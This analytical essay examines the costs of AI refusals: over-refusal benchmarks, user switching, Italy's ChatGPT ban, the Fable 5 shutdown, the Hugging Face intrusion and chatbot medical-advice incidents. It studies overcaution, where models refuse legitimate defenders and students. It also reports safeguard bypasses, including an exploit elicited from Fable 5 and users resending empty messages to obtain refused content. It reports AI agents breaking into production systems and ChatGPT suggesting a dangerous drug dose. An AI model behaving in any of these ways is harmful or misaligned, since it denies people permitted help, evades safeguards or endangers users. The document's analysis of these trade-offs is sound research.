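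The percentage also has no base. Suppose that 5% of all sessions had hit a fallback at launch. Nearly all users might have had one now and then, or 95% of users might never have had one while working virologists had one every time. The diversion shares would be very different in these two cases, because a person who is blocked every day has a much stronger reason to find another model.

### How to test for over-refusal

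Companies' own refusal counts are hard to compare, so researchers use standard sets of questions. The best known are XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui et al.). XSTest pairs safe questions with similar unsafe ones, so a model must distinguish killing a computer process from killing a person. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

These tests show how a model handles hard cases, not how often it refuses ordinary users, because everyday requests, such as for a soup recipe, don't resemble the prompts in OR-Bench. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderate sensitive statements more strictly in their chat windows than through the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. Refusals also change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation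 of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly tests models on more than 400 social issues, and they detected policy changes that the companies had not announced.

The largest recent comparison is Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of 21 open-weight models, published in May 2026. They collected more than 7 million responses to four sets of prompts and had two other AI models classify each as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, although their appendix lists slightly lower rates for a few models, down to 0.04% for Mistral-7B. They also measured harmful compliance, or how often a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt it should refuse.

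| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rates of refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones was −0.032, practically zero. If models that refused more harmless prompts always answered fewer harmful ones, the correlation would have been strongly negative. Airavata, a model built for Indian users, refused more harmless prompts than Qwen and also answered more harmful ones. So a company can't assume that refusing many harmless questions makes its chatbot safer, and it may be able to reduce over-refusals without making the chatbot less safe.

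### Does a developer have to choose?

The audit does not show that a developer can reduce refusals without missing more dangerous requests, because that trade-off occurs within a single system. For example, a company with a good classifier might have to choose between blocking 1% of harmless requests while missing 5% of dangerous ones, and blocking 5% while missing 1%. A company with a poor classifier might have to choose between blocking 10% while missing 40%, and blocking 40% while missing 10%. If the first company picks its lenient setting and the second its strict one, the company that refuses more also misses more. Across many such companies, the correlation between refusals and misses could be zero or even positive.

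The true correlation may be further from zero than −0.032. With only 21 models, that result is statistically compatible with anything from about −0.46 to 0.41. It also depends heavily on Airavata, because no other model comes near its refusal rate. Recalculating from the appendix without Airavata gives a correlation of about −0.4, which would suggest a moderate trade-off. The measure of harmful compliance is also noisy. The two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.356), and one judge's rate for Llama-3.1-8B was ten times the other's. Noise of this kind usually pulls a correlation toward zero.

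Smaller comparisons do show some trade-off between avoiding false refusals and blocking harmful requests. Among the four models that Yuan and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 refused about 4% of the safe prompts and 81% of the unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused about 27% and 91%. (These figures include partial refusals. The 27% comes from the paper's breakdown by prompt type; its main text gives 57%, which is inconsistent with the breakdown.) They also tried to reduce false refusals in other models, for instance by telling the model to ignore the alarming word in a prompt, and warned that this could weaken protection against harmful requests.

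Experiments that change one thing about one model are better evidence on this question than comparisons between models. In Kim and Kim's experiment, removing the stock apology let Llama-3.1-8B answer 32 more of every 100 safe questions in one test, and the worst result for safety was 4 more harmful requests answered out of every 100. Whether that is a good trade depends on the questions. But it is far better than the trade a developer would get by setting a classifier to block less, so how much safety is lost for a given cut in refusals depends partly on engineering.

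### How people take a refusal

How a chatbot refuses may affect what the user does next. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of questions and responses. Of the ways to withhold information, they responded best to partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's actual reasons for asking made almost no difference to how they felt about the response.

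Partial compliance could matter a good deal to the sister in the overdose example. A chatbot that will not discuss doses can still tell her that drowsiness after an overdose is an emergency and that she should call an ambulance. That answer withholds the information the company is worried about and steers her to the safest alternative. But Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models rarely responded this way, and that reward models, which score answers during training, scored partial compliance too low. The study measured opinions, though, which may not predict whether someone accepts a refusal or goes elsewhere.

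Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do after a chatbot refuses them, without deliberately refusing anyone. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. To use this randomness, Kireyev searched two large public collections of conversations for cases in which different people had sent nearly identical prompts and only some had been refused, then measured whether each person sent another message.

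The data covered 15 models, some of them on more than one set of conversations, and gave 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13 and then 10 points over the next two versions. Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but after Kireyev accounted for what they had asked, the gap was only 3 points and could have been chance.

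Some of the people who stayed were trying to get past the refusal. Among GPT-3.5 users in one collection, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Many others sent an empty message, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. These users did not need another supplier, so the restricted chatbot's own diversion share among them was well above zero. A company could easily leave its own chatbot out of its list of alternatives.

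Kireyev's figures can't be read as diversion shares, because a person who stops writing may have given up, opened a new chat, searched the web or gone to another model. People who got an answer may also stop because they have what they needed, so the gap between refused and answered users understates how many leave unsatisfied. The models are now old, and the people in these collections were mostly enthusiasts and testers. The method also works worst where refusals are most common. Llama-2-13b refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

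### Which models gain from refusals

Refusals make people prefer another model when they can compare answers side by side. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers to their prompt. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. According to Kireyev's summary, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%.

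Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect the whole market. Their choice model covers both whether users send a risky prompt at all and which AI model they prefer given that some may refuse. Including the first decision matters because a strict model may discourage people from asking, and an analyst who counted only refusals would miss that effect.

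One study found that companies' closed models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more often. Because closed models are stricter, weaker open-source models can compete for risky prompts, which makes the market less concentrated. If every model had to follow the same moderation rules, open-source models would lose that advantage and closed models could gain market share.

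To a safety team, this result means that risky requests move to models with weaker safeguards, even if an economist would see healthy competition. Uniform rules would reduce that movement whether they made every model strict or every model lenient, but the effect on harm would be very different. The market shares are also only predictions from votes in blind contests, where the second answer appears automatically. Outside those contests, a person who is refused has to know of another model, find it and perhaps pay for it.

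Software developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, because the marketplace gives them access to many companies' models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports, from usage records, that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that some new models mostly attract new demand while others take it from competitors. An app that already uses several models could send a refused request to another one without its user noticing.

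*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, uses more recent weekly data, from August 2025 to February 2026. Lisk wanted to estimate how customers move between models as prices change, but the listed prices of individual models hardly moved, so Lisk had to group models into larger bundles. Neither study covers refusals. A better opportunity to study switching came in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all its users from June 12 until July 1. Usage records from those weeks could show which models people turned to when a leading one suddenly became unavailable.

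### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, because it saw no legal basis for how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the chatbot. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

The first results came out while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and in two countries without a ban, Austria and France. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% is the drop in the chance that a developer who listed an employer or other organization published a new version of a program that day, which was normally about 2.4%. Broader measures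 of activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organization.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for people getting around Italy's ban. On its first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than a synthetic control predicted. They subsided over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had lost output because they were busy trying to regain access.

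A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used different measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, although Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to answers they could not recognize as wrong.

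Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4%. Among the newest quarter of developers, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT came back. The productivity of more experienced developers did not change significantly.

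Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer period, since software takes time to write. That can't fully explain it, because their own weekly figures show the largest drop, about 8%, in the first week of the ban, which includes all four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The papers also differ in their comparison countries, in whom they count as inexperienced, and in how they measure output. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues recorded how much, though Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results held when they used amounts. Until someone runs both methods on the same data, we won't know whether the ban raised or lowered beginners' output.

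The papers also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues date the European releases later, to July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, and conclude that developers had no other general chatbot to switch to. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. To see whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages that it did not. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. A smaller drop in the supported languages is what one would expect if some developers had switched, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the study found no evidence of substantial switching.

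They handled VPNs less convincingly. They repeated the analysis on the first week alone, assuming few people would have set up a VPN so soon, and got similar results. But in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many developers were back on ChatGPT within days, both teams underestimated the effect of losing access to it.

A user who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN faces about the same risk per use as before the ban. In the formula, hᵢ is about equal to h₀, so the ban neither protects these users nor raises their risk, though it wastes their time. If everyone had evaded the ban, it would have prevented no harm and displaced almost none. Searches for VPNs can't show what fraction of users did. None of the three papers measured the risk the ban targeted, which was the misuse of personal data. They measured programmers' lost output, which seldom endangers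 anyone.

Research on refusals has the same gap. Researchers have counted refused prompts, votes, messages, searches and lines of code, but they have not followed refused users to find out who came to harm. In Kireyev's data, the woman who asked about her brother's pills and a student who lost interest would both appear as conversations that stopped after one refusal.

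## What happens when security defenders are refused help?

Most users who are refused help leave no record of what they used next, but security teams sometimes do, because they often publish an account of how they investigated a break-in. In July 2026, Hugging Face published one describing how leading AI models had refused to help and what its staff used instead.

Defenders' security requests are hard to tell from attackers' because both groups ask for much the same things. A defender has to find a flaw in a program before fixing it, and usually confirms that the flaw is dangerous by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. An attacker starts with the same two steps. A company that blocks such requests hinders both groups, so the net effect depends partly on which group has the better alternative.

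### The shutdown of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 US technology and finance companies, and later to many more organizations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with an unusually wide safety margin and a fallback to an older model for security requests. On launch day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security workers complained online that they couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic defensive tasks.

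Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

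The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a law and security scholar who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, as saying that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

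On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a stricter classifier, after being unavailable for just under three weeks. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Why the government acted

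The order gave no specific reason, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials told reporters. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another official said the order covered only Anthropic because no other model on the market exceeded the capability level Mythos had reached.

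Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion during their talks. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite.

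Anthropic's main answer was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to any of them and done equally well, so the shutdown prevented no harm on these tasks.

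But officials also had reason to worry about the next bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The comparison with weaker models doesn't address this risk, because a broader bypass would have unlocked far more in Fable 5 than in Haiku.

How much the Amazon finding should have worried people depends on what they expected beforehand. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow bypasses were likely and that someone would probably find a broad one eventually. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a broad one without success. Anyone who accepted that account should have learned little from one narrow bypass, just as a company that expects two deaths a year learns little from the first. An official who had believed the safeguards could not be bypassed had more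 reason for alarm. Both sides had a stake in how the finding was judged, since Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public and the administration was already fighting the company in court over military use of its models.

### What the security experts objected to

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws, read the research on the bypass after Anthropic shared it privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had merely found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repair, which is work defenders need every day. She wrote that any attempt to block this "would only weaken the model for defense".

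Moussouris had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them.

She was partly right. Anthropic did block the technique, but its new classifier also flags more harmless requests, which is the kind of harm to ordinary programmers that she had predicted. Anthropic has not published how many more. On Anthropic's own evidence, the classifier stops people from getting something that at least eight other models would give them. Considered alone, that benefit seems too small to justify the extra flags, but the classifier also helped to bring the model back and may catch worse attempts.

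Moussouris also signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including security chiefs at Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, who cofounded a security startup, replied that the letter's statements contradict each other.

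If other models were nearly as good as Fable 5, defenders could have switched to them for three weeks and lost little. If Fable 5 was much better, attackers lost a much better tool too. The claim that defenders lost more therefore needs a reason why they find it harder to switch. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, said defenders must follow company policy, while attackers can use whatever they like. A bank, for example, may need weeks to approve a new AI supplier. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how long security teams took to switch in June.

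Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests how much a better model can help defenders. Mozilla said Mythos Preview helped it find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder or counted differently the second time, but the better model could still account for much of the gap.

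Most defenders had never had that ability, so they did not lose it on June 12. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, whereas Fable 5 was already passing much of this work to an older model. When Fable 5 became unavailable, a typical security team lost a strong programming assistant for a few weeks. The Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 lost more, but their access was only three days old.

The order may also have slower effects, though so far these are predictions. Several European politicians said it showed the danger of relying on American AI. That concern could eventually lead hospitals and companies to choose models that are weaker or harder to monitor. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Officials would then be less able to spot the next dangerous flaw.

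### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July 9 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and used them to move through the company's internal network. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also used AI, detected the intrusion. The security team had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

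According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face wrote that this took hours instead of the usual days.

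At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full ability. The attackers were indeed less restricted than the defenders, but this was because their developer had loosened the restrictions, not because a criminal had jailbroken them or downloaded an unrestricted model.

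Refusals clearly pushed a legitimate user to another model in this case, but it is much less clear that they caused any harm. The substitute did the job, and it was safer than the original in one respect, because the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's own systems. The company recommended that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

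Any substitution harm lies in the delay between the first refusal and getting GLM-5.2 working. Until a team knows which credentials an intruder has taken, it can't be sure it has cancelled them all. Hugging Face did not report how long the delay lasted. The saving of days doesn't measure it, because that figure compares AI with ordinary methods, not GLM-5.2 with the models that refused. If a commercial model had answered at once, the team might have finished a few minutes or half a day sooner.

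Few victims would have coped as well as Hugging Face, which distributes open models as its business and had the staff and hardware to run a large one in an emergency. A small hospital with the same log and the same refusals might have had to read the log by hand or wait for a consultant. One reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether organizations without expensive servers would be left "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that a handful of small machines could run GLM-5.2. An organization would still need someone to set them up. After the incident, OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models, which may help in the next one.

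Others drew broader conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack, and that open models are the quickest remedy. Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Sacks wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Five weeks earlier, he had defended the order against Fable 5 by saying that Anthropic was putting its product ahead of safety. To satisfy both complaints, a company would need safeguards that block attackers but still let defenders work.

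The stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced on July 1 may not explain why its models refused to help the victim of an attack less than two weeks later, and they might have refused in June too. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's longer report, names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused, but does not attribute the refusals to the new classifier. Fable 5 had been blocking a wide range of security work since its launch. Anthropic described the new classifier as a safeguard for Fable 5, yet Opus also refused.

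Opus's refusal also shows a weakness of fallbacks. Passing a blocked request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 does little for a defender if Opus refuses too.

### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how three AI models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

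| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Contains a word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such word | 11.2% |
| Says that the user has authorization | 21.8% |
| Does not say so | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused requests containing attack-related words 2.72 times as often as other requests. They also refused students who said they were on the defending team more often than students who gave no explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of authorization as a trick because attackers so often make them falsely.

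These figures could be too high because a program counted refusals by searching for telltale phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful answer that told a student to delete a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal. Such errors would inflate the figures most for malware and exploits, the topics where the study found the most refusals.

To check the program, three of the researchers read 200 responses, half of which it had marked as refusals. They judged 35% of the 200 to be refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate may not be one. Their agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 marked responses were not refusals, and that the program missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. In the full data, unmarked responses outnumber marked ones by seven to one. If the same error rates hold there, the missed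 refusals roughly offset the false ones, and the true total is still about 12%. The comparisons between types of request are more doubtful, because the errors are probably not spread evenly across types.

Some of the groups are also very small. Judging from the percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack-related word, and about ten of those also claimed authorization. Models refused half of those ten, the highest rate in the study. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each kind of task, so the 43.8% refusal rate could be based on as few as 16 requests, with 7 refused.

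The best evidence about authorization comes from an experiment in which Campbell and colleagues reworded requests to remove claims of authorization while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of the drop may be chance, because a model sometimes answers a request on the second try after refusing it once. They report no control in which they sent the original requests again.

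For newer models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the launch-day complaints about Fable 5 and the Hugging Face case. The 2024 models refused none of the competition's log-analysis requests, while newer ones blocked Hugging Face's log. This doesn't show that models have become stricter, because a student's question about how to search a log is far less alarming than thousands of real attack commands pasted in by a company.

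### The case for keeping restrictions

Attackers also benefit when a model answers, and the Hugging Face break-in is some of the best evidence. With their refusals reduced and the usual classifiers off, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws and got into a real company's production systems. In the same month, the security company Sysdig reported ransomware that an AI agent had deployed without human help. The safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's investigators are meant to make such attacks harder.

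The number of refusals is also a poor measure of the balance of harm. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the benefits of defense are spread over many users, who each gain a little, whereas a few capable groups and a few attacks account for most of the damage. Refusing a thousand students might do less harm than one successful attack on a power grid. The overdose example had the same problem of unequal risk, but here the people behind most of the risk are trying to cause harm.

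Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content instead of by what the user says about it. Reviewers would ask how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage the attack could do and how much expertise the answer would replace. They would weigh these risks against how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. In one test, three leading models refused to collect passwords from cloud storage and erase the activity logs when the request began with an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the same actions followed a different introduction. Attackers can get around such a safeguard by not mentioning their plans, and the students who truthfully explained themselves got more refusals.

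By these criteria, Hugging Face's request looks fairly safe to answer. Explaining an attack that has already happened helps the victim a great deal and does little of the work of a new attack. But a provider can't be certain that the log comes from a victim, because an attacker might submit the same log to find out why an attack failed.

Restrictions can also be useful even if they only work for a few months, because that is long enough to repair a lot of software. The signatories of the Stamos letter noted that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and took this as a reason to lift the order. Project Glasswing was meant to take advantage of such a delay by keeping Mythos from the public while defenders used it. If Mozilla's figures are any guide, an attacker with only an older model would find far fewer flaws in the meantime.

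The alternatives may become restricted too. Forlini reports that the administration also initially asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards against hacking.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict because their developers can't force people to run a classifier on their own machines. A developer could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, so that every copy would lack the knowledge, though someone with enough skill and data might be able to train it back in. But defenders would lose the knowledge too, and the developer couldn't restore it for verified professionals by changing a setting.

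### The data needed to compute net harm

For security refusals, most of the inputs to the calculation are missing.

| What the calculation needs | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often models block defenders | About 12% of requests in a student competition, for models from 2024 | The rate for current models during real investigations |
| Where blocked defenders go | Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 | The shares that switch, rephrase, call a consultant or go without |
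| What the switch costs them | Nothing measured | Hours lost, and the extra damage an intruder does in each hour |
| What attackers lose | Eight other models matched Fable 5 on one task | Attackers' success with the restricted model and with their best alternative |
| How long the advantage lasts | Signatories of the Stamos letter put it at months | The date when an open-weight model matches the restricted one |

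Suppose, as an invented example, that safeguards block 1,000 security teams a year in the middle of an investigation. Of these teams, 70% have a substitute model ready and lose one hour, while the other 30% have none and lose 48 hours. The average delay is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 48, or 15.1 hours. If each hour of delay adds $2,000 of damage, the refusals cost about $30 million a year. If a serious attack costs $10 million, the safeguards have to prevent about three a year to break even, counting only attacks that could not have been carried out with another model.

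Teams that go without a substitute bear nearly all of that cost. If every team had one ready, as Hugging Face recommends, the cost would drop to $2 million a year, and the same safeguards would break even by preventing one serious attack every five years.

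## What happens when people are refused health, drug or crisis help?

When a chatbot refuses a security team, the team can set up another model in an hour. Someone asking about pills or suicidal thoughts may not have another model ready or time to set one up. But they may also have better alternatives than a security team does, because doctors, poison helplines and ambulances exist to help with these problems.

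### The incidents

Early on May 31, 2025, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug that acts somewhat like an opioid. He felt sick and asked whether Xanax, a sedative, would help. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but suggested a dose. Nelson died within hours, with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his system. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported that his mother told the US Congress that ChatGPT had assured him the mixture was safe.

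ChatGPT refused Nelson's first questions about drugs, but he kept using it for eighteen months and its answers gradually became more permissive, so the dangerous alternative in his case was the same chatbot later on. Many of the people in Kireyev's data also repeated a refused request, though within minutes instead of months.

Other cases involve ordinary medicines and symptoms. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was then hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him.

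In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the drug that controlled her seizures. No court has tested that claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

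Wan's parents also argue that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Winters makes the same accusation. If courts accept it, a company could be liable for giving any personal medical advice, however good that advice is on average, and its safest response would be to stop giving it.

### What Illinois banned

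State lawmakers have mostly restricted therapy rather than drug advice. The strictest early law was Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed on August 1, 2025. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. Licensed therapists may use AI for billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it counsel clients or detect emotions, or let it write treatment plans without their review. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

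The law governs what companies and therapists offer. It does not penalize people for asking a chatbot for help or require chatbots to refuse them. AEI, a think tank, points out that this leaves it unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because its maker does not sell it as therapy but many people use it that way.

Illinois's law prohibiting AI therapy is hard to trace to one incident. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from IDFPR, the state department that enforces the law, cites a news report about a chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a former addict. The addict was fictional, and the report can't have prompted the law because it came out on May 31, 2025. Representative Bob Morgan had introduced the bill in January, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), and it was on its way to the governor by May 30, according to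 NASW-Illinois' *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*.

NASW-Illinois, the state's social workers' association, helped write the bill and lobbied for it. The main examples in its appeal to members, *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, were a 14-year-old's suicide and a message in which Google's Gemini told a user to "please die". Gemini is a general assistant, so the law may not cover products like it. The department also listed protecting therapists' jobs among the law's benefits. Both a worried public and a profession with jobs to protect wanted the rule, so it is difficult to say how much the incidents mattered.

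### Where Illinois users could go

Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, reported how companies reacted to the Illinois law. The company behind Ash, an app it called the first AI designed for therapy, immediately blocked new users in the state. In its notice, the company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. Earkick kept its chatbot, which looks like a cartoon panda, available in Illinois. Around the same time, it changed its website's description of the panda from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care".

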